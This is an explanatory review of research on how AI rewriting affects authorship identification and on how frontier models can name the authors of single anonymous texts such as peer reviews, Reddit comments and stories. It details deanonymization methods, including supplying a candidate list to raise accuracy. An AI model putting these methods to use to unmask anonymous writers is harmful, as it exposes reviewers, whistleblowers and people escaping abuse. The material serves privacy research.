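On personal writing, LUAR lost most of its ability to identify people, keeping 16% of its advantage over guessing on blogs and 21% on email. The program that counts letters and words kept 51% on blogs and 68% on email. The drops are too large to be explained by which messages the researchers happened to test, but the size of the email drop is uncertain because that test covered only 20 people. Malik and Awan estimate LUAR's loss at 31 to 71 points on email, compared with 58 to 74 on blogs.

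Enron employees signed their emails and quoted earlier ones, and both programs had learned to identify authors partly from these signatures and quotations. The assistant removed some of this material along with features of style. When Malik and Awan stripped out sign-off names and quoted text, LUAR's accuracy on the original emails fell from 71% to 58%, while its accuracy on the rewritten emails stayed at about 19%. The drop caused by rewriting shrank from 52.5 points to 39. A person could have removed the signatures by hand, so the smaller drop better measures the assistant's effect on the employees' idiolects.

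Commercial assistants reduced accuracy about as much as the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards and might have scrambled writers' styles simply by writing badly. After heavy rewriting by GPT-4o mini, LUAR's accuracy fell by 58.5 percentage points on blogs and 53.8 on email. After Gemini Flash, it fell by 60.5 and 52.5. That would leave LUAR with 21–23% accuracy on blogs, slightly more than after the small model, and about 18% on email.

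### Why the journalists stayed identifiable

LUAR identified the right journalist for 71 of the 100 news articles before rewriting and for 70 afterwards. It didn't need style to tell these 25 journalists apart, because a reporter on a fixed beat keeps returning to the same people, organisations and events, and a rewrite for clarity leaves those in place. The assistant did change their style, since accuracy on the rewritten articles fell substantially when Malik and Awan identified the journalists by function words alone.

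*Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023), a survey that now covers work up to September 2026, describes an experiment showing how much differences in subject can help a model tell authors apart. The model had to distinguish pairs of Reddit texts by the same author from pairs by different authors. Its AUC was 0.79 when the different authors could come from anywhere on the site, but 0.58, not far above chance, when they came from the same conversation and so were discussing the same thing.

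In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found that the subject matter of American news articles is less useful for identifying a journalist when there are many candidates. They gave GPT-4.1 search tools and a set of style measurements, such as sentence length and vocabulary. In the easier test, it had up to 500 articles by one journalist and had to pick out that journalist's articles from a batch in which half were by other people. Its F1 was 0.827 on the originals and 0.762 after a language model had paraphrased them. In the harder test, it had to search a database of journalists and name three possible authors. The true author was among the three for 15.6% of the original articles but only 3.5% of the paraphrased ones.

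So paraphrasing barely hindered a searcher who had one suspect, but it defeated most searches that began without one. A likely reason is that 25 journalists can each cover a different beat, while in a large database many reporters share each beat and only their style distinguishes them.

### Grammar fixes and requests to keep one's voice

Correcting grammar did much less to hide the bloggers, so a writer who wants only that gains little anonymity. With the light instruction, the program that counts letters and words lost 5 points on blogs and 3.7 on email, and the loss on email was too small to distinguish from chance. Malik and Awan also tried a conventional grammar corrector that does not generate new text. With it, LUAR lost 15 points on blogs, leaving its accuracy at 66.5%.

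That assumes the assistant corrects only grammar. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, studied a related problem, identifying a writer's first language from their English. They made increasingly heavy edits to the same 450 essays, written by learners with nine first languages. GPT-4o guessed the writer's first language with 88.9% accuracy from the originals and 85.1% after a human expert's minimal corrections. When GPT-4o mini corrected the grammar with no limit on its edits, accuracy dropped to 64.9%. The model changed much more than errors, and its version differed from the expert's by about 26 words in every hundred. After a full paraphrase, accuracy was 28.7%.

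Paraphrasing can remove habits that grammar correction leaves in place, as it did in one essay by a Hindi speaker. The writer kept introducing points with "As we know", a habit that Uluslu and colleagues think may come from South Asian schooling. The phrase is not a mistake, so it survived both kinds of grammar correction, and GPT-4o still guessed that the writer was a Hindi speaker. The paraphrase reduced the repetition and replaced other unusual phrases with standard ones, and GPT-4o then guessed Chinese. A writer's individual style includes many such habits that a grammar checker would not flag.

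Asking the assistant to preserve the author's voice was not enough for people who want to sound like themselves. In Malik and Awan's experiment, the program that counts letters and words lost less of its ability to identify the writer with this instruction, but LUAR still lost most of it. This fits van Nuenen's results on personal stories.

### Is the author really erased?

The title *The Assistant Erased You* overstates the paper's results. LUAR's 15% accuracy on blogs is 7.5 times chance among 50 people, and its 19% on email is nearly four times chance. A manager who accused LUAR's top match would accuse the wrong blogger 85% of the time, though the match could still suggest whom to question first.

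The other program, which counts letters and words, is more worrying for the writer. After heavy rewriting, it still identified the right blogger 42.5% of the time, 21 times better than guessing, and the right Enron employee 65% of the time. Malik and Awan correctly argue that programs which respond to content understate the loss of style. But a searcher would use whichever program works best, whether it matches someone's punctuation or the names of their children. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a similar finding by Richburg and colleagues. Author identification generally got worse on text that people and models had written together, but methods based on counting short sequences were more stable at authorship verification.

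Writers are easier to identify from several posts than from one. Malik and Awan pooled posts by the same unknown author and had LUAR pick the author from 20 bloggers. With original posts, it identified every author once it had eight posts from each. With heavily rewritten posts, its accuracy levelled off near 50%. That is still about ten times the 5% expected from guessing, although the researchers conclude that pooling does not recover an erased identity.

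The simple model of between-author and within-author variance does not explain the plateau, because it predicts that more text should keep helping. Pooling cancels out the differences between one message and the next, but not a change that affects every message in the same way, as AI rewriting can when rewritten posts are compared with old, unassisted ones. As the number of posts grows, each blogger's pooled rewrites should settle in one place, closest either to that blogger's own profile or to somebody else's. If this is what happened, 50% means that LUAR would identify about ten of the 20 bloggers almost every time and the other ten almost never, rather than having an even chance of identifying each one. An individual writer would have no easy way to know which group they were in.

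Retraining on rewritten text would also help the searcher. *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that it recovered part of the lost accuracy. Malik and Awan trained their programs only on unassisted text, so their figures describe a searcher who has someone's old emails but does not adapt to the rewriting.

### How far the result extends

Khan and colleagues also tested ordinary paraphrase, as a baseline for a method of deliberate disguise. They had Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, paraphrase texts from two collections, then tried to identify the writers using classifiers trained on the original texts. The classifier's F1 fell from 66 to 37 out of 100 for ten bloggers, and from 77 to 29 for the nine people who had posted the most Google reviews in Illinois. A random guess would be right about one time in ten for either group, so the paraphrases hid the writers only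 partly, much as in Malik and Awan's experiment. The two blog results aren't fully independent, because both teams drew their bloggers from the same public collection. Khan and colleagues suspected that their classifier was using leftover content as well as style.

The split between personal writing and writing whose subject helps identify the author also appears with a very different method, asking chatbots to name authors from memory. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Frontier models need only one text*, before and after Gemini 4 Argon rewrote the texts with instructions to hide the style. Success on private peer reviews fell from about 41% to 15%, but Claude Opus 5.5's success on scientific papers fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%.

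Malik and Awan tested at most 50 candidates at a time, and their programs always knew that the true author was among them, so they describe their accuracy figures as an upper bound. Wang's survey shows that accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows, even without rewriting. One neural model fell from 91% with 10 candidates to 72% with 250, and an older method that counts letter sequences fell from almost 100% with two authors to 46% with 10,000 bloggers. A search that succeeds 15% of the time among 50 people would presumably find very few authors among 10,000. The small number of candidates therefore made identification easier in Malik and Awan's experiment, although ruling out training on rewritten text made it harder.

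The assistant in the experiment also rewrote every test message once, from beginning to end. In ordinary use, people reject some suggestions, ask for changes to one paragraph, and type over the result, all of which could restore their own habits. Many messages are written without an assistant. Wang cites a collection of German forum posts, reviews and fan fiction, written between 2004 and 2025, whose compilers found no measurable change in the era of AI. Heavy rewriting can hide who wrote a particular message, but that doesn't mean people writing online have become harder to tell apart.

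Malik and Awan also tested only whether programs could identify the writer. A colleague who knows the writer's opinions, jokes and grievances may recognise who wrote a rewritten message when LUAR cannot. Malik and Awan recommend testing this with human readers.

They also raise the possibility of what they call double erasure, in which a heavily rewritten message may be hard both to trace to its author and to recognise as AI-assisted. They tested only the tracing. For the difficulty of recognising AI assistance they rely on research from 2023, and detection has improved since then. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised AI prose in 81% of the texts in which a model had written up or revised a person's ideas. Lighter editing is harder to spot. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, found that stylometric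 features separate AI-edited text from human writing much less well than they separate it from text a model generated. But an edit that leaves the text so close to human writing has probably left many of the author's habits in it too.

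## Eighty-one writers and their AI drafts: can personal style be put back?

In the rewriting experiments, the assistant produced the final version, but in practice many people edit what an assistant gives them, and some use assistants that learn from their past writing. Either could restore the features of personal style that rewriting removes, making writers easier to identify.

### What the writers put back

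*Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, by Connor Baumler and colleagues at the University of Maryland, is a study of post-editing. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data and recruited 100 fluent English speakers online. They excluded those who never edited a draft or did not finish, leaving 81. Each participant saw a list of eight kinds of personal writing, including wedding vows, apologies, eulogies and condolence letters, and chose six where sounding like themselves mattered to them.

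Participants began each task by listing some details, which the researchers encouraged them to invent. They wrote two of the six texts alone. For the other four, OpenAI's o4-mini turned their details into a draft of about 150 words, which they edited for at least two minutes to reflect their own style.

The researchers measured style with LUAR, which represents a text as a list of numbers called an embedding. They compared texts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions and falls as they diverge. They compared each AI draft, before and after editing, with texts its editor had written alone and with other AI drafts.

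On the tasks where participants said personal style mattered most, editing raised a draft's similarity to the editor's own writing from about 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered its similarity to AI drafts from about 0.73 to 0.69. This closed about two-fifths of the gap, but the edited text was still closer to the model's style than to the editor's.

Participants' edits brought a draft closer to their own unassisted writing than to other participants' writing, rather than just making it sound more human in general. When a searcher compares an unsigned text with several people's old emails, traces of AI style should make it a poorer match for all the candidates, while the editor's own changes favour only one of them.

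A searcher who relies on a fixed similarity cut-off would do worse, because participants' edited drafts resembled other people's edited drafts more than their own unassisted writing. The searcher could therefore attribute two people's edited letters to one person, and miss that the same person wrote both an edited letter and an unedited one.

Editing also restored only about a third of the variety across participants that was lost in the AI drafts. The edited texts were about 0.7 standard deviations more varied than the raw AI drafts, but about 1.4 standard deviations less varied than the unassisted texts.

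### What people notice in their own writing

Small habits could make a draft much more similar to its editor's own writing. One participant added two lines to a draft, with a misspelled word and no space after two of the commas. In their unassisted writing, this person had left out the space after all six commas. Across all the participants' unassisted texts, 13 commas lacked a space and 861 had one. The two added lines raised the draft's similarity to that participant's own writing from 0.57 to 0.80, and correcting the errors lowered it to 0.70. More generally, edits that made the prose less correct brought it closer to the editor's own writing than to anyone else's. A hasty addition can therefore undo much of the disguise an AI draft provides.

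Participants' edits mostly addressed well-known signs of AI writing. They used five times as many contractions as the drafts and deleted 23% of the 254 em dashes. But they removed words such as *exploring*, *guiding* and *understanding* only twice each, although each appeared 15 to 30 times in the drafts they edited. The model used these words dozens of times, while participants writing alone used them at most once.

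Even so, participants judged that their edited drafts represented their style as well as the texts they had written alone. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.24) with LUAR's measurements. Baumler and colleagues suggest that participants may have missed the remaining AI features, or that LUAR may measure features that people don't consider part of their voice. Either way, writers cannot judge how identifiable a text is by reading it, because software used to identify them may rely on features they don't notice.

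The study is an imperfect guide to everyday writing. The assisted and unassisted texts came from different tasks, so some of the measured distance may reflect the difference between, for example, a eulogy and a thank-you note. Nobody was going to receive the letters, and participants might have worked harder on real ones. When they considered style less important to a task, they removed only about half as much of the AI style, which suggests that routine office emails would stay closer to the model's style. The researchers used LUAR to identify authors only from the unassisted texts, so the study doesn't show how often LUAR would identify the right person from an edited draft.

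### When people try not to sound like AI

Some writers deliberately avoid the style of chatbots. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, reports that the frequency of the verb *delve* in scholarly databases rose by more than 1,500% between 2022 and 2024, then fell after researchers and online communities had named it as a sign of ChatGPT. The word *significant*, which ChatGPT also favours but which attracted less attention, kept spreading. Baumler's participants similarly removed dashes but left *exploring*.

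If models learn from what people write, they will eventually pick up the habits people adopt to sound human. Mezeklieva simulated this with 105 native English speakers in 21 chains of five. Each chain began with a news article of about 200 words by GPT-5.2. The first person edited it so that a professor would believe a human had written it, explained each change, and said whether the new version was more convincing. GPT-5.2 then received the edits and explanations, with instructions to infer the person's strategies and apply them to two other articles. The next person saw the results as examples of how the AI now wrote, and edited the first person's version to sound even more human.

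All 21 chains reached the fifth person, though a chain would have stopped early if two people in a row had judged their edits a failure. Only five of the 105 participants said they had not improved the text, and three of those had changed nothing. Four of the five were in the last two rounds, which may mean the task was getting harder.

The vocabulary of the articles narrowed steadily. Mezeklieva measured how long a text goes on before its words start repeating. The articles began at roughly 115 to 290 on this measure, and scores fell by about ten points with each person in a chain. The score also fell when Mezeklieva pooled all the articles from each round. Chains that began with the most varied vocabulary tended to lose that variety fastest. Many participants described using simpler words or shorter sentences, but the measure of sentence structure showed no consistent change.

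People who avoid AI style may therefore end up sounding like one another, because plain words are the easiest way to avoid it. The experiment can't show that the wish to sound human caused the narrowing, since no chains edited the articles for any other purpose, and five rounds of ordinary editing might have had a similar effect. Only the participants judged whether their edits worked. Each final article mixes the work of five editors and a model, so the experiment also can't show whether individual writers became harder to identify.

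### Assistants that imitate their user

An assistant that wrote like its user would save them the editing. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested whether language models can imitate ordinary people's style from a few samples. They used emails, blogs, news articles and forum posts by 400 people. Each model received five texts by one person and a summary of a sixth, and had to write the sixth in that person's style. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise the writers from their real texts, then checked whether the right person was among the classifiers' top five guesses for each imitation.

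The table shows how often this happened when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the imitations. In most tests, that model did about as well as the others or better.

| Kind of writing | Candidates | The person's real texts | Imitation from five samples | Summary only, no samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 50 | 94.9% | 92.2% | 87.7% |
| Emails | 150 | 79.8% | 59.6% | 28.9% |
| Blogs | 100 | 95.5% | 44.3% | 19.6% |
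| Forum posts | 100 | 89.7% | 35.6% | 19.1% |

Wang and colleagues concluded that the models could partly imitate people in structured writing such as news and email but struggled with blogs and forums. The news figures are weak evidence about style, since subject matter probably identified most journalists even without writing samples, as in Malik and Awan's test. Giving the model more samples, up to ten, made little difference.

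Giving the model five samples of a user's writing doubled the share of emails and blog posts for which the right person was among the top five guesses. The samples made the text easier to trace to its user, even though the model had not copied the style well enough to satisfy the researchers. Some of the gain on email may come from sign-offs, which the model could have copied from the samples.

Results also depend on how people use the model. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* cites research by Zeng and Nini in which GPT-4o, prompted in several ways to copy a person's style, failed to get past established authorship verification systems. It also cites a 2025 study in which more strategic attacks with open models succeeded in up to 78% of impersonation attempts.

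AI imitations of a person's writing can be inaccurate and still be easy to link to one another. *PersonalBench* had Qwen 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, imitate 50 bloggers using samples of their posts, a written description of their style, or samples plus other people's writing as examples of what to avoid. On LUAR's similarity scale, real posts by the same blogger averaged 0.76, and real posts by two different bloggers averaged 0.63. The imitations scored only about 0.5 against the blogger they were imitating, so they were less similar to that blogger's writing than a different blogger's posts typically were.

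Yet the imitations differed consistently from blogger to blogger. Two sets imitating the same blogger had a similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.86 for sets imitating different bloggers, and LUAR gave the higher score to the same-blogger pair 92% of the time. Subject matter may explain part of this, because the prompts summarised each blogger's own posts. But the result suggests that a searcher could link two pseudonymous accounts if one person wrote both with the same personalised assistant, even without any of that person's unassisted writing.

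*PersonalBench* concluded that matching a person's style more closely probably requires fine-tuning, or further training, on their writing. Chakravorty (2026), in *Small Is Enough*, tried this with one scientist's papers. Three small models paraphrased 487 paragraphs, and Chakravorty trained other small models, of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to turn most of the paraphrases back into the originals. On paragraphs these models had not seen, five chatbot judges scored their output 22% lower for AI-like writing than the paraphrases.

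But the writer's own style barely returned. A classifier trained to separate the scientist's paragraphs from AI paraphrases gave the rewritten paragraphs only a 51–53% probability of being the scientist's. Measures such as sentence length and punctuation rates hardly moved toward the scientist's usual values. The system mainly removed the signs of AI, which is a separate task from restoring a particular person's style. Because the study had only one user, we can't tell whether fine-tuning would work better for people whose writing is more distinctive than scientific papers.

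### Why a better likeness is easier to trace

As assistants get better at imitating their users, those users should become easier to identify. If readers can recognise a friend's voice in a letter, the wording must contain something that sets the friend apart, and software can learn to detect it too.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style!*, built one training method for both purposes. Inside a language model, a passage becomes long lists of numbers. The researchers first had a model rewrite each author's passages as plain statements that kept the facts and dropped the phrasing. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on those statements to find the directions in the lists that mostly carry content. If *V* holds those directions and *x* is one of the lists, the method replaces *x* with

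*x* − *VV*ᵀ*x*,

which removes the part of *x* that lies along them. The researchers then trained a new version on the authors' original passages with this part missing, which pushes it to rely more on style.

The training task determines whether the result is an authorship attribution system, which names the author of a passage, or an imitator, which writes a passage in a given author's style. The attribution system beat the strongest earlier method by up to 29% on collections of literature, social media and news, and the imitator produced text closer to the target authors' styles than earlier methods did. Work that improves a personalised assistant may therefore also improve tools for identifying its users.

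Arefin and Hammad (2026), in *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, measured how well an assistant preserves a user's voice when identifying details are removed from its record of that user. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 the past tweets of 250 Twitter users and had it paraphrase a new message to suit each user. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged whether the paraphrase or a real tweet by the user better fitted the user's history, and on average chose the paraphrase 49.7% of the time.

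Arefin and Hammad then had Claude rewrite the tweet histories to remove slang, personal details, cultural references and mentions of niche interests. With these histories, the judges chose Claude's version only 13% of the time. The researchers conclude that the features that make a paraphrase sound like its author also make the author identifiable. Their experiment supports the first half of that claim better than the second, because the judges compared resemblance and did not try to identify the user among other people. The 49.7% may also be too high, since language models used as judges tend to favour fluent text, and the two judges agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

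Nearly half of the anonymised histories still contained details of the user's personal life, compared with 82% before anonymisation. An assistant working from such a history could leave out a user's slang but still mention their children.

For now, a text written with an assistant's help can still sound to users like their own while losing much of what identifies them. Baumler's participants felt that their edited drafts sounded like them. Prompts to preserve a writer's voice fall short in much the same way. This gap between how personal a text feels and how identifiable it is may protect some people by accident. It would shrink if developers made assistants reproduce writers' less noticeable habits too, and users would have no obvious sign of the change.

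### Who wants a recognisable voice

Most people writing under their own names have good reasons to keep their voice. A condolence letter means more when the recipient believes the sender chose the words, and some commenters in an online discussion called AI-assisted wedding vows "icky". Baumler's participants were much more willing to use a text when they felt it sounded like them (correlation 0.77). Even so, when asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 preferred editing an AI draft, 20 preferred writing alone, and three would use the draft unchanged.

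A recognisable voice also helps readers judge whether the person who signed a message wrote it, and so hold that person to account. Assistants weaken that evidence if they imitate their users well. Baumler and colleagues warn that removing the traces of AI from a draft, or not disclosing its use, makes it harder for readers to know whom they are dealing with. An employee could sign a convincing apology in their own style after contributing little more than a few bullet points. Writers also have a reason to avoid sounding like a chatbot, since it can bring accusations of using one, whether or not they did.

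Other people want to hide parts of who they are. In the same study, white participants were mostly neutral about whether their race or ethnicity should come across in their writing. Participants from other groups were more divided, with some wanting it to show and others wanting it hidden. A turn of phrase that friends would be glad to recognize in a birthday speech could be dangerous for a whistleblower or someone escaping an abusive partner.

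The same person may want to sound like themselves in a letter to a grieving friend and to stay anonymous when posting a complaint about an employer. An assistant that applies its user's style to everything by default would write the complaint in the same style as the letter.

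## Naming the author of a single unsigned text

Someone with no writing samples to compare can still ask a language model who wrote an unsigned text, since the model may have learned the author's work in training. Desai and colleagues tested how often current models can name the author when given a single text and no other information.

### One text and one question

The team told each model to name the author as precisely as it could, even when unsure. They adapted the prompt from one they had used to test whether models can spot AI-written text. The model had to list the features it noticed, quote a passage for each, and finish with a name and a confidence score. It had no web access, candidate list or writing samples. The team tested Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 4 Argon from Google, GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only one with publicly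 downloadable weights.

If a model's training data included a signed copy of a text, the model could name the author from memory. To rule that out, the team used 18,677 texts that either were never public with their authors' names or appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 came out after the team finished collecting, but its knowledge cutoff is June 2026.

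Most of the texts are peer reviews, which researchers write to judge papers submitted to a journal or conference. The largest collection holds 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the paper, was a programme co-chair of that conference. He ran these tests himself with approval from his university's ethics board, and sent the AI companies only the text of each review.

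The remaining texts are 398 reviews that six researchers contributed from their own files, 1,559 signed reviews published by 47 journals, 120 new papers on language technology, 206 stories and novel excerpts, and 1,258 Reddit comments of at least 200 words. The team removed names, bylines and author biographies, and left out Reddit comments that contained the commenter's username or linked to a personal page, but kept reviewers' citations of their own papers.

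They also avoided chat apps. In an early run, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written. Anyone who tests their own anonymity from a logged-in account could get a similarly misleading result.

### How often the models were right

The table shows the percentage of texts for which each model named the right person. For papers, any co-author counted.

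| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Six researchers' own reviews | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Signed journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
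| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

Someone guessing at random among the 3,342 ICML reviewers would be right 0.03% of the time, and the models didn't have the list. The ICML scores count names with abbreviated first names or missing middle names as correct. If only exact matches count, Fable's score drops to 50.2%.

The first version of the paper did not include the ICML result. Weinberg (2026) quoted that version on 24 November in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. The main figure for peer review in that version was 56%, from the six researchers' reviews, and the team said a study of thousands of reviews was under way. On 29 November the Chinese technology journalist 一水 (2026) reported the ICML scores in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*. The article gives 55.4% for Fable, where the paper now has 55.5%,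 and its scores for the other four models match the paper's.

Six people are too few to support a general claim, and two of them were senior researchers, who were much easier for the models to identify. Opus 5.5 identified those two from 66% of their ordinary reviews and the other four from 23% of theirs. The ICML collection is stronger evidence because it covers thousands of reviewers at every career stage, and Fable did about as well on it.

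Models are also improving quickly. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 named nearly twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5, which came out less than two months earlier.

On Reddit, success at naming the author depended heavily on how much that person had written, which the team measured by counting their posts and comments in the same forum over the year to May 2026.

| Posts and comments in the forum that year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
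|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2.1% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9% | 36.0% |

Prolific users also contributed more comments to the test, which raises the overall score. Fable named only 26% of the 860 users even once. Accuracy also varied by forum. Fable named the author of 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++ but only 13% in one where people ask anthropologists questions. The researchers suggest that AI companies may have favoured programming forums when choosing training data.

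A Reddit username is often a pseudonym, so naming it doesn't necessarily reveal a real person. The risk is greater for someone who keeps a busy main account and posts something sensitive from a new one. If a model names the main account, everything the person has said there can help identify them.

With fiction, Fable identified the author of all 34 stories by writers whose books had at least 10,000 ratings on Goodreads. It did so for half of the stories by writers with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and for 4% of those by writers with no Goodreads profile. It also did better on longer stories, naming the author of 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, although each of these groups had only about 30 stories.

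### How a model can recognise an author from memory

A language model is trained to predict the next word of text, much of which comes with a name or username attached. It predicts better if it associates a name with certain subjects, opinions and turns of phrase. Someone who asks the model who wrote an unsigned text is using the same associations to get from the writing to a name. They don't need to supply reference texts, because the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, already contain traces of those texts.

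Desai and colleagues couldn't check this directly, since AI companies don't publish their training data. Instead, they gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. The ratings predicted success well. Fable identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0, and 76% of those by people it rated 3. Opus identified 92% of the stories by authors it rated very familiar, 20% of those by authors it rated moderately familiar, and none of the 91 by authors it rated unfamiliar.

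Opus's ratings also predicted which Reddit users it could name, with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the users' posting counts. Direct measures of exposure were weaker predictors. For ICML reviewers, the best one was how often a person's name appears near the name of a machine learning conference in a public text collection. It had a correlation of only 0.31 with Fable's success at naming them, compared with 0.13 for their number of papers and 0.11 for their citations.

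Another experiment suggests that a model can learn more about a person than a list of facts. The researchers gave Opus 565 Reddit usernames, each with a forum, and asked it to write two comments in each user's style without seeing any samples. They then asked it who had written each comment. Of the 166 users whom Opus had rated familiar and had also named from real comments, it named 74 (45%) from at least one imitation. Of the 149 it had neither rated familiar nor named, it recognised none. However, the same model wrote and judged the imitations, so the result doesn't show that another reader would find them convincing. The imitations may also have reproduced users' favourite topics more than their phrasing.

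A model can recall fainter memories when it reasons longer before answering, and users can set how much it reasons. On Reddit accounts that Fable rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest, though the group had only about 19 accounts. On accounts it knew very well, it was right almost 90% of the time at every setting. It identified none of the unfamiliar accounts below the highest setting, where it identified 8%. The main results come from the companies' default settings, so a determined searcher could do somewhat better.

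People cannot remove what a released model has already learned about them, even if they delete every post. The ICML result also shows that the author of an anonymous text can become identifiable years later. The reviewers wrote in 2020, when no program could have identified them from a single review without samples of their writing. The models that identified them in 2026 could have learned from six more years of their published work.

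### What paraphrasing removed

To test a defence, the team had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, with instructions to make the author's style harder to identify while keeping the content and meaning. Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the authors, and the table gives their average success on the two rewrites. The journal reviews are a subset of about 700.

| Texts | Opus 5.5, originals | Opus 5.5, rewrites | Argon, originals | Argon, rewrites |
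|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six researchers' own reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 40.7% | 14.9% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Signed journal reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.3% | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 31.7% | 25.0% |

Having a model rewrite the text cut success at naming the author by more than 60% on the six researchers' reviews, about a third on Reddit comments and journal reviews, and 10–21% on stories and papers. Desai and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Their prompt asked the model to disguise the author, so an ordinary request to improve a draft would probably protect people less.

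A novelist's characters and plots, or a research group's methods and citations, remain after a rewrite, much as the topics the journalists wrote about did in Malik and Awan's study.

It is less clear why the journal reviews kept so much more of their authors' identity than the six researchers' reviews did, but citations may be part of the reason. Only 106 of the 1,559 journal reviews cite the reviewer's own work, yet they account for about a third of Opus's correct answers, and a faithful paraphrase keeps the citations.

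Paraphrasing protected well-known authors the least. Opus correctly attributed 32 of the 34 stories by writers it rated very familiar, and still attributed an average of 27.5 after rewriting. The team did not test Fable on the rewrites or rewrite the ICML reviews, so we don't know how well paraphrasing protects against the strongest model.

Reviews that an AI had apparently written were far harder to trace. Fable named the reviewer for only 3.5% of the 770 journal reviews that the AI-text detector Pangram labelled AI-written, compared with 23.8% of those labelled a mixture of human and AI writing and 45.4% of those labelled human. The rate for papers rose in the same order, from 13.3% of those labelled AI-written to 84.8% of those labelled human, but each of those two groups had only about 30 papers.

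Fable was therefore about thirteen times as likely to name the reviewer when the writing was human as when it was AI-written, while Argon's paraphrases reduced the other models' success on journal reviews by only a third. The comparison is not controlled, because reviewers who use AI may be less well known than those who don't. But a real difference is plausible, because a paraphrase keeps the reviewer's own objections to the paper, whereas a reviewer who asks a chatbot for the whole review may contribute none. If so, people hide their identity much better when an assistant supplies the ideas than when it only rewords them, but that does not help a whistleblower with something specific to report.

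### Expertise or style?

Guessing who works on a subject does not explain most of Opus's success at naming peer reviewers. The researchers gave Opus only the title and abstract of the paper under review and asked who the reviewer was. It was right for 2% of the journal reviews that Pangram had not labelled AI-written, compared with 28.4% when it read the review itself.

A paper's author was easier to guess from its subject. The team took 34 recent papers that Pangram labelled human-written and asked Opus to name two researchers who work on each paper's problem. Opus named one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When it read the full text and guessed who wrote it, it named an author for 76%.

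These tests separate the topic from the full text, but the full text still contains expertise as well as style. Reviewers notice particular flaws, bring up particular earlier work and sometimes describe themselves. For one review in *Nature Sustainability*, Fable listed as clues the writer's description of themselves as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist's reading of the debate over whether economic growth makes people happier, and British spelling with slightly non-native grammar. A paraphrase would remove the spelling and grammar clues but could leave the others.

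Style played a larger part in identifying some of the fiction. Fable correctly attributed a new story to Joyce Carol Oates with 93% confidence, citing its subject matter, fragments without subjects, sentences beginning with "For", and menacing speech without quotation marks.

These explanations may not describe how a model reached its answer. Across 5,000 ICML reviews, though, Fable more often mentioned technical reasoning or references to earlier research when it was right, and the layout of the review when it was wrong. The results on rewritten text are better evidence because they measure what happens when much of the style changes and the content stays the same. By that measure, style accounted for more than half of the models' success on the six researchers' reviews, but only a small part of it on papers.

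A second objection is that machine learning reviewers are a small group and easy to identify. Picking one person out of 3,342 takes less than 12 bits of information, compared with 17 for one in 100,000, and most reviewers publish research under their own names. The high scores on reviews therefore don't apply to people in general, as the Reddit figures confirm.

But a small pool of candidates makes reviewers easier to identify. ICML publishes a list of its reviewers, which a disgruntled author could paste into the prompt. When the researchers did this for 2,000 reviews, Fable's accuracy rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. The highest possible score was 84.1% because some reviewers had opted out of the list, so Fable identified the writers of about nine in ten reviews by people on it.

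### When the model names the wrong person

Across all the recent public texts, Fable named the right author 27% of the time. Its confidence scores help separate the right answers from the wrong ones. It gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. A searcher who used only those answers would keep about four-fifths of the correct names, but would still get the wrong person for roughly 100 of the 3,100 or so texts. Only 0.3% of Fable's answers were both wrong and at least 80% confident.

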